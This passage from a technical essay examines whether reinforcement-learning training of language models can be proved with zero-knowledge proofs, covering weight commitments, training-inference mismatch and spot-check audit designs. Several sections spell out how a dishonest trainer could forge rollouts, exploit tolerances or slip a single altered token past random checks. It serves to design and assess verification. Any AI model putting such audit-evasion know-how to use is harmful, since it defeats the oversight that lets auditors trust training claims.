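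The proof has to cover the rounding, or a trainer could sample from one model and update another. Inference provers have never had to do this. Solberg's conversion program converts a 32-billion-parameter model to integers in less than four minutes, but it runs outside the proof. It mixes the coordinates of the model's internal state to spread out extreme values, and it picks number scales by running the model on a sample text. Anyone can repeat this for a model with public weights. For secret weights that change at every step, the developer would have to fix the mixing and the scales before training and keep the master weights in the mixed form. The conversion then becomes a single rounding per weight, which takes about two lookups in Sable. Because Adam treats each weight separately, training in the mixed form differs slightly from training in the original coordinates.

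Sable's 8-bit weights are coarser than BF16. In a column whose largest weight is 0.1, neighbouring values are about 0.001 apart, eight times the gap between BF16 values near 0.02. With updates of 0.000001, about one weight in a thousand would change in each step. The policy would still learn, because different weights cross a rounding boundary at each step, but nobody appears to have measured how well RL works with a sampling model this coarse.

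### New commitments after every update

In Song's design for inference, the provider commits to the weights when it publishes the model and keeps using that commitment even when it changes the sampling key. An RL run that updates every weight needs a new commitment at each step, so each commitment covers only one step's rollouts, perhaps 2,048.

Making a new commitment at every step adds little to the total work. FlashProve's 39-minute commitment adds about 1.1 seconds for each of 2,048 rollouts, while proving a 4,000-token rollout at FlashProve's usual rate takes about 36 seconds. The delay is a bigger problem. The trainer has to commit to the new weights before it learns the random numbers for the next batch, so sampling has to wait. At 39 minutes per step, a 500-step run would spend more than 13 days waiting. At the 232 seconds that Liao and colleagues need for a 7-billion-parameter model,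 it would spend 32 hours.

Only the commitment to the rounded weights Q has to be ready that early. The master weights and running averages follow from values the trainer has already committed to, so their commitments can wait. Sable might need less than half a minute to commit to Q. It committed to about 600 billion values within the 398 seconds of its longest proof, and a 32-billion-parameter model has about a twentieth as many weights.

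The small number of changed weights could shorten the wait further. VeriLoRA's commitments are sums with one term for each weight, so the prover could update an old commitment by adding terms only for the weights that changed. If 1% of the weights changed, the 232 seconds might fall to two or three. This wouldn't work for Sable, which uses an encoding that spreads each weight over millions of values before hashing them, so changing a single weight changes nearly all of those values.

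Adapters avoid most of the problem. The table compares them with full training for a 7-billion-parameter model that has 32 layers, with rank-8 adapters on one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in each layer:

| | Full training | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that change at each step | 6.7 billion | 2.1 million |
| Running averages for Adam | 13.4 billion | 4.2 million |
| Commitment to the base model | New at every step | Made once |
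| Weights to round at every step | All | Adapters only, or none |

The adapters are small enough that the trainer can keep them in high precision during sampling, which also removes most of the rounding problem. But the trainer has to keep them separate from the base weights. Inference software often saves time by merging the two, replacing W with W + BA. The merged matrix needs a new commitment after every update, and rounding it to 8 bits could erase much of what the adapters had learned.

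### Is RL just another loss function?

Liang and colleagues claim that GRPO, like DPO and PPO, only replaces the training loss. For GRPO, the coefficient formula mostly supports this. A GRPO update is a supervised update with a different weight on each token, and computing that weight takes only comparisons, small tables and a few divisions. A team that could prove full supervised training of a large model could probably prove GRPO updates soon afterwards. Liang and colleagues understate the work for PPO, which also requires training a second network, the value model. Their prover doesn't test the claim because it leaves out the backward pass and the optimizer.

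That still doesn't show where the replies came from. Suppose a trainer writes four replies by hand, gives its favourite a score of 1 and the others 0, and proves a GRPO update on them. The advantages are 1.732 and −0.577, the backward pass is correct, and the new weights follow from the old ones. On the first gradient step, the importance ratio doesn't reveal the fraud either, because the circuit divides the policy's probability for each reply by itself. The ratio is therefore 1, as it is for a real rollout, even if the policy gave the handwritten text a probability of almost zero.

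## When the inference engine and the trainer disagree

The update formulas assume that the policy assigns each token a single probability. In practice, the inference engine, which generates the rollouts, and the trainer, which updates the weights, often compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Developers call this training-inference mismatch, and a proof has to specify which probabilities count as the policy's.

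### Why developers use two programs

Generation and training make different demands on a GPU. The inference engine generates many replies at once, one token at a time, and needs memory for the intermediate results of earlier tokens. The trainer processes each finished reply all at once and needs memory for gradients and Adam's running averages. Speed matters most during generation, which took about 80% of each training step in a measurement cited in *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Developers therefore generate replies with a fast engine such as vLLM or SGLang and train with a library such as FSDP or Megatron that splits a large model's training across many GPUs.

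### Where the probabilities diverge

In floating-point arithmetic, the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds it down to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if the software adds the two 1s first, it gets 256 + 2 = 258. GPUs usually keep running totals in 32 bits, where order still affects the result, but the differences are much smaller.

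The order of additions can change with the number of GPUs or the number of replies in a batch. An engine also chooses between several kernels (small GPU programs for one operation) based on its load, and these kernels group the additions differently. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran SGLang on the same 1,319 school maths problems under three different loads, always taking the most likely token. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer changed on 33.

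Programs can also round at different points. A program that runs two operations separately often stores the result of the first in BF16, while one that fuses them into a single kernel keeps that result in 32 bits. Suppose the first operation gives 1.003 and the second multiplies by 3. Near 1, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.008 apart, so the first program stores 1 and ends with 3. The fused program computes 3.009, which rounds to 3.0156. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) calls this a rounding-location mismatch.

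Mixture-of-experts models have a further problem, because each layer sends a token only to the experts with the highest scores. If two experts score 0.2501 and 0.2500, a tiny error can reverse their ranking and send the token through a different expert's weights. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the output scores of two engines. For an ordinary model, the differences were small and looked like rounding errors. For a mixture-of-experts model, most were small but a few were very large, especially when the engines had picked different experts at many layers.

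The average difference is usually modest. vLLM's *Announcing vime* (2026) reports a run in which the engine's and trainer's log-probabilities for a token differed by about 0.028 on average, or roughly 3% in probability, which its developers consider good alignment. But individual tokens can differ much more. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports tokens with differences near 1.0, a factor of 2.7 in probability. In one example, the engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most likely token was a colon followed by a line break.

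### Runs that collapse

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch to the BF16 number format. FP16 also has 16 bits, but it uses 10 of them for the fraction where BF16 uses 7, so its values are eight times closer together. However, it covers a much smaller range, so very small gradients would round to zero. To prevent this, the trainer multiplies the loss by a large constant before the backward pass and divides the gradients by it afterwards.

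To test the formats, Qi and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer each problem in a maths dataset 40 times and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved 20% to 80% of the time. With a sound RL method, the model should eventually learn to solve nearly all of them. With BF16, GRPO's accuracy peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another, then got worse. With FP16, the runs were stable and reached about 99%. FP16 also made training more stable for a 14-billion-parameter model, a mixture-of-experts model and a LoRA run. Keeping BF16 in the trainer and generating in 32 bits worked too, but generation was almost three times slower.

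Zhong and colleagues isolated the mismatch more directly by building VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and comparing it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs. For a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, the reward with vLLM rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact it reached 0.753.

The average size of the mismatch poorly predicts the harm it does. Ke and colleagues changed where the trainer rounds in one part of the model, the calculation that encodes each token's position. In the three models they measured, this reduced the average mismatch by only 3% to 22%. Yet it prevented collapse in all four models they trained and slowed the training computation by about 1% to 2%. They suggest that errors in some places may affect the updates far more than errors in others.

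All of these runs used maths problems, and several reused the same 1,460 many times. Jiang (2026), in *IsoExec*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 50 steps and saw no meaningful gain in reward from removing nearly all the mismatch. So a mismatch can ruin a long run, but many runs may work despite one.

### Correcting the update

Developers can also leave both programs unchanged and adjust the loss to correct for the difference between them. Suppose the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the engine gives it 0.2. In 100 rollouts that reach this point, the engine samples the token about 20 times, while the trainer's policy would have sampled it about 30 times. Multiplying the gradient from each of the 20 by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 makes them count as 30. This is importance sampling, but the ratio is between probabilities from two programs instead of two sets of weights.

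If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.05 and the engine gave it 0.001, the ratio is 50, and that one token could dominate the batch. Truncated importance sampling caps the ratio, often at 2, which makes the correction slightly wrong on average but much less erratic. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, truncation only delayed the collapse of BF16 training. A stricter method, which drops whole replies whose overall ratio is too high, kept training stable but reached 95% instead of 99%. Both methods need an extra forward pass in the trainer, which Qi and colleagues put at about 25% of the training compute.

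Yu and colleagues propose a cap that depends on how confident the trainer is. If p is the trainer's probability for a token and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, the ratio is exactly

k = p + (1 − p) × e^ε

If e^ε is 2, the ratio is 1.5 for a token with p = 0.5 but only 1.01 for one with p = 0.99, so a fixed cap of 2 would miss a large disagreement about a confident token. The method instead caps k at 1 + λ × (1 − p), which treats equal disagreements equally. For very confident tokens, the gap between this cap and 1 is smaller than the precision of the stored log-probabilities, so the gap needs a minimum width. Without one, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%. A proof of the correction would have to include details such as this minimum.

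The correction also depends on whether GRPO's own importance ratio uses an old probability that the trainer recomputes or the one that the engine recorded. Zhong and colleagues tried both with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The reward eventually fell to almost zero with recomputed values and to about 0.4 with recorded ones, while the VeXact run stayed around 0.93. Recomputing makes every ratio 1 on the first gradient step, which hides the mismatch. Using the recorded values accounts for it, but the gradient still comes from the trainer's version of the model, and an update that raises a token's probability there may lower it in the engine. Capping the ratios and rejecting badly mismatched replies together came close to the VeXact result.

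*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the main cause of this disagreement in mixture-of-experts models. Its method, router replay, records which experts the inference engine used for each token and has the trainer use the same ones. A proof of training must take these recorded choices from the sampling proof. Otherwise, a trainer could send tokens through whichever experts suited it.

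### Matching every bit

The most thorough solution is to make the inference engine and the trainer produce identical bits. This requires batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each reply in the same order whatever else is in the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the first such kernels, from Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, added about 62% to generation time, and SGLang reduced this to about 34%. *BlockLock* (2026) found that vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled generation time, while keeping the shape of the batch fixed added only 5% to 7%.

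Matching the trainer takes more work, because it often spreads the model over a different number of GPUs than the engine does. Zhang, Ding and colleagues, in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, fix the order of additions within and across GPUs, so that the result doesn't depend on how many there are. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an open-source RL run in which every probability matched, after the developers had checked every kernel in the forward pass. Jiang and Xin and colleagues later did this much faster:

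| System | Model trained | Training time compared with an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM with TorchTitan | Qwen3 1.7B | 2.4 times |
| IsoExec | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1.25 times |
| Detent | Llama-3.1-8B | up to 1.04 times per token |
| Detent | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.18 times per token |

Detent is fast because it keeps the engine's fast kernels and fixes only the few settings that let the batch affect which one runs. In the Llama run, the trainer reproduced the probability of every token in all 100 steps. An ordinary trainer matched only 1% to 48% of tokens exactly.

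These systems match the forward pass. A proof of the update also needs an exact definition of the backward pass, including the order in which the GPUs add up their gradients.

### Which function is the policy?

The relation y = Sample(W, x, randomness) is incomplete unless it specifies the arithmetic. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, greedy decoding with the same weights picks "that" in the inference engine but a different token in the trainer.

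A developer could resolve this with any of four relations:

| Relation | What the training system must do | What the prover must show | Freedom left to a dishonest trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One integer model | Generate and train with the same integer forward pass | One integer pass per rollout | None |
| Exact floating point | Fix every kernel, rounding point and order of additions | Every rounding, for both programs unless they match | None |
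| Closeness within a tolerance | Nothing new | A pass in the prover's arithmetic and a limit on the differences | Choosing tokens near a boundary and tilting the update |
| Proved correction | Record the engine's probabilities and apply a declared correction | Both passes and the correction | None, if the engine's probabilities are proved too |

If the inference engine and the trainer run the same integer model, the mismatch disappears, because integer sums are the same in any order and on any number of GPUs. One forward pass can then serve both the sampling proof and the first gradient step. The developer would have to write an integer trainer and define its backward pass, since rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which blocks the gradient. A common solution in low-precision training is to ignore the rounding when computing gradients. The closest work that Ke and colleagues cite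 is QaRL, which uses the engine's low-bit matrix products in the trainer's forward pass. QaRL still needs an importance correction, so its trainer doesn't match the engine exactly. Nobody appears to have run RL on a language model with both the engine and the trainer using a provable integer model.

Exact floating point would let developers keep the number formats they use now. Jiang's system already has something like the necessary specification. Its "execution contract" lists the kernel for each part of the model, its version, the precision of its totals and how it splits long sums. Both programs compare a hash of this contract before they start, and a developer could publish that hash before training. But the contract only names the kernels, and a proof would need an exact account of what each one computes. That account would also be specific to the hardware. Detent's guarantee, for example,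 holds only within one deployment, so a developer who moved to a different GPU halfway through a run would need a new relation. The proof would also take a lot of computation, because sumcheck proves an exact sum with one rounding at the end, while a floating-point program rounds many times during the sum.

### What a tolerance would allow

Allowing a tolerance requires the least change to the training system, because the developer trains as usual. The proof shows that the recorded log-probabilities are within a set margin of those computed in the prover's arithmetic. But the proof also has to accept any token that the random number could have selected within that margin.

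Suppose that at 200 positions in a reply, the policy is split evenly between two tokens. The software picks the first token if the random number is below 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.028, the average difference in the vLLM run, the boundary could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.514, so about 2.8% of draws would allow either token. The trainer could then choose either token at five or six positions. Each choice doubles the number of acceptable replies, so the trainer could pick from 32 to 64 replies even if the seed comes from outside.

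In practice, the tolerance would have to be looser, because honestly generated tokens sometimes differ by 1.0. At that tolerance, the boundary could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.82, and the trainer could choose the token at 63% of those positions. The proof could instead set a tight limit and allow a few exceptions, but a dishonest trainer would use the exceptions on the tokens that decide the score.

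The trainer could also use the tolerance to bias the update. Ordinary rounding errors point in different directions and partly cancel out over a batch, but a dishonest trainer could choose errors that all favour the same kind of reply. A limit on the average error would not prevent this. Ke and colleagues' results suggest that small differences in the right place can determine whether a run succeeds.

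### Proving the correction

The last relation allows the two programs to differ and makes the difference part of the recipe. The prover shows that the engine's arithmetic produced each token with probability q, that the trainer's arithmetic gives it probability p, and that the update used the declared function of p/q. Proving the correction takes little work, because it needs only one exponential and one comparison per token, but proving the second forward pass takes far more.

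The engine's probabilities must be proved correct as well as recorded. Suppose both programs give a token a probability of 0.3, so its correct weight is 1. If the trainer falsely recorded the engine's probability q as 0.15, the weight would double, and if it recorded q as 1, the weight would fall to 0.3. If the recipe rejects badly mismatched rollouts, the trainer could discard any rollout by recording false values for it.

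The record must also describe the distribution that produced the token. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) warn in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that with top-p sampling, the probabilities an engine reports may not be the ones it sampled from. In the earlier three-token example, the probability of "no" is 1,507/6,157 = 0.245 under plain sampling and 1,507/5,603 = 0.269 after top-p removes "maybe". Using the wrong probability would change the token's weight by about 10%.

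This relation allows the inference engine and the trainer to use different integer formats, such as 8-bit integers for fast generation and higher-precision ones for training. The developer still can't keep an ordinary floating-point trainer, because the prover has to prove the trainer's pass.

### An integer sampler with a 16-bit trainer

If a developer generated rollouts with a provable integer model such as Sable's and left the trainer in BF16, each reply would have a valid sampling proof, but the mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer would be much larger than in ordinary RL.

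Some engines use FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, for speed. Li and colleagues measured an average log-probability gap of about 0.02 per token between an FP8 engine and a BF16 trainer, compared with less than 0.001 for a BF16 engine. Positive and negative differences cancel in these averages, so they are smaller than vLLM's figure. The FP8 gap stayed about the same throughout training. Over a long reply, it added up to 8.9, so the two programs' probabilities for the whole text differed by a factor of about 7,000.

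Sable's 8.3% rise in perplexity corresponds to a gap of about 0.08 per token, four times the gap with FP8. The comparison is rough, because Solberg measured perplexity on ordinary text and Li and colleagues used the model's own replies. If the gap were similar on rollouts, it would add up to about 320 over 4,000 tokens, and any method that rejects replies by their overall ratio would reject nearly all of them.

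Per-token corrections could still work. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on number puzzles for 40 steps. It solved 46.5% of test puzzles after training without a mismatch, 26.4% with an uncorrected FP8 engine, and 43.2% with truncated importance sampling. Score centering, which subtracts the average gradient that the engine's own choices would produce at each position, restored the score to 46.5%. Qiu and colleagues also found that an 8-billion-parameter model lost accuracy with an uncorrected FP8 engine and regained it with truncated importance sampling. Their FP8 engine generated text 10% to 20% faster, whereas proofs would be a Sable-style engine's only benefit to offset the mismatch.

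Making the trainer more precise doesn't help. In *defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in trl*, Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues report that a model failed to learn the simple task of ending its reply immediately when the trainer ran at its default 32-bit precision. Ke and colleagues likewise found that training was stable when the trainer and the inference engine both compiled the model or neither did, but collapsed when only one did.

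A 16-bit trainer would also undo much of the benefit of the sampling proof. Even if the corrected run went well, the weights would come from floating-point arithmetic that the integer proof doesn't cover. The developer would still need to prove the update's arithmetic, either exactly or to within a tolerance.

### Rollouts from older weights

Many RL systems add a second source of mismatch on purpose. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* explains that in synchronous training, the trainer can't start computing gradients until every reply in the batch is finished. Asynchronous systems avoid this delay by generating the next rollouts while the trainer is still processing the last ones, so the rollouts come from weights one or more updates old. In OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout*, the smallest possible lag is about one step.

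Li and colleagues separate the two sources by computing a third probability, using the trainer's arithmetic and the engine's older weights. The total difference for a token is then

log p_new − log q = (log p_new − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q)

where p_new and p_old are the trainer's probabilities with the new and old weights, and q is the engine's. The first bracket is the lag and the second is the numerical mismatch. Suppose the engine gave a token 0.20, the trainer gives it 0.21 with the same weights, and the updates since then have raised this to 0.30. The lag is log(0.30/0.21) = 0.36 and the numerical mismatch is log(0.21/0.20) = 0.05.

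The numerical part of the mismatch stayed constant during training, but the lag grew by a factor of about a hundred when the engine kept its initial weights for all 40 steps. Lag can also cause more lag, because stale rollouts distort the update, and the distorted update moves the trainer further from the engine. In the puzzle test, this lag reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 0.2% without a correction. Score centering, which had worked perfectly for FP8, only reached 12.2%, and importance sampling with centering reached 32.0%. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of mismatch it has before it declares a correction. Proving how much of the mismatch is of each kind requires the extra forward pass, unless both programs share the same arithmetic.

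A proof must link each rollout to the commitment for the exact weights that produced it. The recipe must also specify which version of the weights to use. If it accepted any of the last four versions, a trainer could generate a reply to each prompt with all four, using the same seed, and submit the one it preferred. In many systems, the version depends on when new weights reach the engine, which an auditor can't check. A fixed rule, such as always using weights that are two updates old, removes this choice and still lets generation and training overlap. The random numbers for a batch must then be generated after the commitment to those older weights.

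Some engines load new weights in the middle of a reply, which makes sampling harder to prove because each token needs its own version number. If the engine keeps its stored results for earlier tokens, later tokens depend on a mixture of old and new weights, and a teacher-forced pass with either version alone would give the wrong probabilities. If the engine recomputes those results after every change, the prover can use ordinary passes but needs one for each version. The simplest rule to prove is to use the same weights for the whole reply.

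A fixed lag also shortens the wait for new commitments, because the engine can generate from weights that already have a commitment while other machines commit to newer weights. If a training step takes 10 minutes and a commitment takes 39 minutes, as FlashProve's does, a lag of four steps would remove the wait, as long as four machines make commitments in parallel. The developer would then have to check that its recipe still trains well with rollouts that are four updates old.

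## Two proposals that prove less than the whole run

A full proof of RL would have to cover the sampling, scoring and update in every step, all in matching arithmetic. Two proposals from 2026 would prove less. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose that a developer commit to every training step and then prove small random parts of the run. Liang and colleagues' system, zkLLMPoT, proves only how the finished model performs, on inputs that an auditor picks after the developer has committed to the weights. Neither design covers RL yet, but an RL developer could use ideas from both.

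### The 500,000-fold estimate

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues present their design as an answer to a discouraging estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) of how states could check each other's compliance with AI rules. In a footnote, Baker, Kulp and colleagues put the computing overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times. They took zkLLM's time of 803 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model on an A100 and assumed that it was the time needed to prove one token. Ordinary software processes 668 tokens per second with the same model and GPU, so the estimated overhead is 803 × 668, or about 536,000 times.

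But the 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens. Xia and colleagues give 0.39 seconds per token, which reduces the overhead to about 260 times. That is probably too low, because a GPU reads a finished text much faster than it generates one, and zkLLM proves only the reading. An A100 at maximum speed would need about 0.17 seconds to read 2,048 tokens with this model, so the overhead is at most about 4,700 times. This is consistent with *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which puts the typical overhead of short proofs at 1,000 times or more.

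The footnote is also about inference, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite it as an overhead for training. They estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and describe this as about five orders of magnitude lower than the footnote's figure. The two figures measure different things, because the 2% to 10% is what the developer spends on making the run checkable and excludes the proofs.

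### Committing to every step

The design covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict existing text, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It works like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a training specification. The specification lists every operation in a training step, including number formats and the order of additions. It stays private, which answers an objection by Baker and colleagues that existing proofs reveal the model's architecture.
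2. At every step, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer. The developer publishes the hashes in a chain, so it can't change an earlier entry without changing all the later ones.
3. The auditor's devices hash the data that passes between servers.
4. When training ends, the auditor signs the last entry in the chain and reveals a random seed that it committed to before the run. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the developer has to prove.
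5. The developer reruns each selected step from stored weights and gives the intermediate results to a zkVM. The zkVM checks that they match the published hashes and that the selected calculations are correct.

The network devices are meant to stop a developer from inventing a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. However, they can't detect data that moves between GPUs inside one server, and nobody has yet worked out a stable way to match the bytes on the cable to the numbers in the model.

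In asynchronous RL, these devices might also show when new weights reached the inference engine, if the engine and the trainer run on different servers.

The auditor has to reveal the seed after the prover has made its commitments. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) built a similar system for inference and measured what happens when the prover's commitments determine the sample instead. On GPT-2, a prover could forge a result, see which parts it would have to prove, and try again if they would expose the forgery. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. If a sample had a 99% chance of exposing the forgery, the prover would need about 100 attempts, which would take just over a second.

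Before training, the developer can also make promises that each step proof then enforces, such as a limit on total computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest promising that a run will contain no RL phase.

### Circuits for floating-point numbers

Sable and VeriLoRA prove an integer or fixed-point version of the model. This design would prove the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed.

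A floating-point number is an integer times a power of two, and a circuit can treat the two parts separately. In BF16, 1.5 is 192 × 2⁻⁷ and 2.5 is 160 × 2⁻⁶. The circuit multiplies the integers and adds the exponents, which gives 30,720 × 2⁻¹³, or 3.75. It then has to add this to a 32-bit running total, say 16,777,216. Above that value, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart, so the exact sum of 16,777,219.75 rounds to 16,777,220. The prover supplies the rounded total, and the circuit checks that it is within 1 of the exact sum.

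Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, the equations the prover must satisfy. Activation functions are easier because BF16 has only 65,536 possible values, so one table can list the output for every input.

Sumcheck can't handle the matrix products here, because the GPU rounds after every addition. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B as their example. One of its matrix products takes about 550 billion multiplications for a text of 2,048 tokens. Each multiplication needs 90 constraints, so proving the whole product would take 1,024 GPUs more than 13 hours. The design therefore checks 4,605 of the product's 34 million results, which takes about seven seconds.

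Most of the published figures are estimates:

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | 1.6% to 8.2% more time | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s |
| Hashing during training | 0.5% to 1.5% more time | Estimated for a program that still needs optimising |
| Total training overhead at 405 billion parameters | 2% to 10% | Extrapolated from the two figures above |
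| Constraints per multiplication and addition | 90 | Estimated, with a range of 50 to 150 |
| Proving speed | 1 million constraints per second per GPU | Assumed, and possibly optimistic |
| Proof of one full step, with sampled results | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, or $14,000 | Calculated from the estimates |
| Time until a working prototype | 36 months | Forecast |

The measured overhead rose with the length of the text, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192, which is a problem for RL runs with long replies. The test did not include tensor parallelism, which splits each layer among the GPUs in a server. The faster of two repeatable settings for tensor parallelism reduced communication speed by 64%, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say it could make each step 6% to 10% longer. RL would also need a repeatable inference engine.

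The developer can afford the proofs only because it makes so few of them. In the example run, 100,000 steps cost $100 million, or $1,000 per step, and proving a full step costs 14 times as much as running it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving ten full steps and about 10,600 smaller pieces, for about $326,000.

The backward pass is the riskiest part. Nobody has proved one for a language model in native floating-point arithmetic, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. Each type of GPU would also need its own circuit.

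### Why random checks suit pre-training better than RL

If a fraction f of the results is wrong, k random checks all miss the errors with probability (1 − f)^k. If 1% of the results are wrong, 4,605 checks all miss the errors with probability 0.99^4,605, or about 10⁻²⁰. Passing these checks is strong evidence in pre-training, where changing a few of the millions of numbers in a matrix would normally have little effect on the model.

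In RL, a trainer can gain a lot from a very small change. Take a step with 2,048 rollouts of 4,000 tokens each, and suppose each check lands on a random token position:

| What the trainer alters | Share of positions | Chance that 4,605 checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of all positions | 1 in 100 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| One whole rollout | 1 in 2,048 | 11% |
| One token | 1 in 8.2 million | 99.94% |

About 94,000 checks would reduce the risk of missing one wholly altered rollout to 10⁻²⁰, but no reasonable number helps when only a single token is altered. If the trainer corrects one digit of a wrong answer and then runs the model honestly on the altered text, every later calculation is correct, and the only false statement in the record is that the random draw selected that digit.

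Proving every draw in full wouldn't solve this if the developer only spot-checks the matrix products behind it. The developer could raise the model's score for the digit it wants and then draw honestly from the altered scores. That changes only one of the more than a trillion numbers in the step. Sampling in RL therefore needs a complete proof of the forward pass, as in Sable, rather than spot checks of individual results.

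Spot checks of whole steps have a similar weakness. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who checks k of T steps has only about a k/T chance of catching a single bad one. In an RL run of 500 steps with 20 audited, that is 4%. The trainer could use the one bad step to replace the model with one trained elsewhere and then continue honestly.

An auditor could make this harder by checking a few thousand random weights at every step. Adam limits how far a weight can move in one step, so a replacement model would usually exceed that limit in most of its weights. At the proving speed in the table, the check would take roughly 20 seconds on one GPU. But a model from a different RL run with the same starting point might be close enough to reach in a few steps. If five of the 500 steps were false, 20 audits would catch at least one only about 18% of the time.

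Lim and Yong ran into the same limit on a real model. They divided a forward pass through Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces and proved the first, the last and three random ones, which took 21 minutes on a server with 2 TB of memory. A single false piece among the other 161 had a 3 in 161 chance of being selected, or 1.9%. The auditor would need 37 independent audits of the same error to have an even chance of finding it.

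Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues link their approach to the PCP theorem, the result that a verifier can check a suitably written proof by reading a few random places in it. The theorem depends on first rewriting the proof in a redundant form, so that one error spreads over a large part of it. A raw record of a computation has no such redundancy, as Lim and Yong point out about their own system, and neither does the training record in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design.

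A failed check may be the result of a hardware fault rather than a forgery. Chips occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such events in a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. If an auditor ignores isolated errors for this reason, an isolated forgery would also go unchallenged.

### What the blueprint says about RL

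Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. RL post-training is number 11, or OP-11. According to OP-11, the design still lacks:

- random seeds and sampling settings for every rollout in the specification;
- a proof that the stored rollouts are what the committed policy produces with those seeds;
- a commitment to the reference model, usually the model before RL;
- a commitment to the scorer, which for a reward model includes a record of its own training;
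- a check of PPO's clipping condition for each sampled token.

They recommend starting with maths and coding tasks that a program can score, because this removes the need to verify a reward model.

The list in OP-11 is a reasonable outline, but it is missing several requirements. It puts the seeds in a specification that the developer writes, without requiring them to come from outside. It has no rule to stop the developer from leaving out rollouts, doesn't mention human labels or live websites, and doesn't estimate the proving time. It groups DPO with methods that train on fresh rollouts, although DPO on fixed pairs needs no sampling during training.

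Spot checks create the biggest gap. OP-11 describes RL as an extension of the base protocol, but the base protocol is practical because it checks only a tiny share of each matrix product. If rollouts need complete forward passes, the developer has to either prove every multiplication at 90 constraints each or switch to integer arithmetic and sumcheck. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are looking for a version of sumcheck that tolerates rounding, which might reduce the main proving work by a factor of 10 to 100. But a tolerance would also give the trainer some choice over tokens near a boundary.

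### zkLLMPoT: testing the finished model

zkLLMPoT avoids all of this by leaving the training run out of the relation. Its name is short for a zero-knowledge proof of training, but what it proves is a test result. The order of events matters:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's average loss on a text, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The developer fixes the circuit for the model and the measure, then commits to the weights.
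3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves the result.
5. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid and the result is in the agreed range.

If the developer saw the texts before committing to the model, it could train on them and inflate its score. The same protocol can compare the model's loss for two groups of people, or measure how well the model predicts a particular private document. Predicting it well is a common sign that the model memorised the document in training. The protocol can also show that the model improved on an earlier committed version.

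Liang and colleagues report that, for a 512-token text, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds on an A100 for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor can check a proof in less than half a second. The developer also commits to the weights once per model, which takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model.

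Liang and colleagues calculated these proving times by timing the main operations separately, on made-up data with the dimensions of real models, then multiplying each time by how often the model uses that operation and adding the results. They measured the matrix products directly but estimated some costs of the non-linear functions from curves. The totals therefore give little indication of how much work it takes to join the operations, and they leave out any operation that the benchmarks didn't cover. These gaps matter less because Solberg has timed complete forward-pass proofs for a larger model on longer texts, though without zero knowledge.

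### From loss to average reward

Loss is a poor measure of RL because it shows how well a model predicts text that someone else supplies, while RL is meant to improve the replies the model writes itself. An RL version of zkLLMPoT would have to prove that the committed model generated each reply and that a declared scorer gave it a certain reward. A developer could do this with the sampling and scoring proofs already described, without proving any updates.

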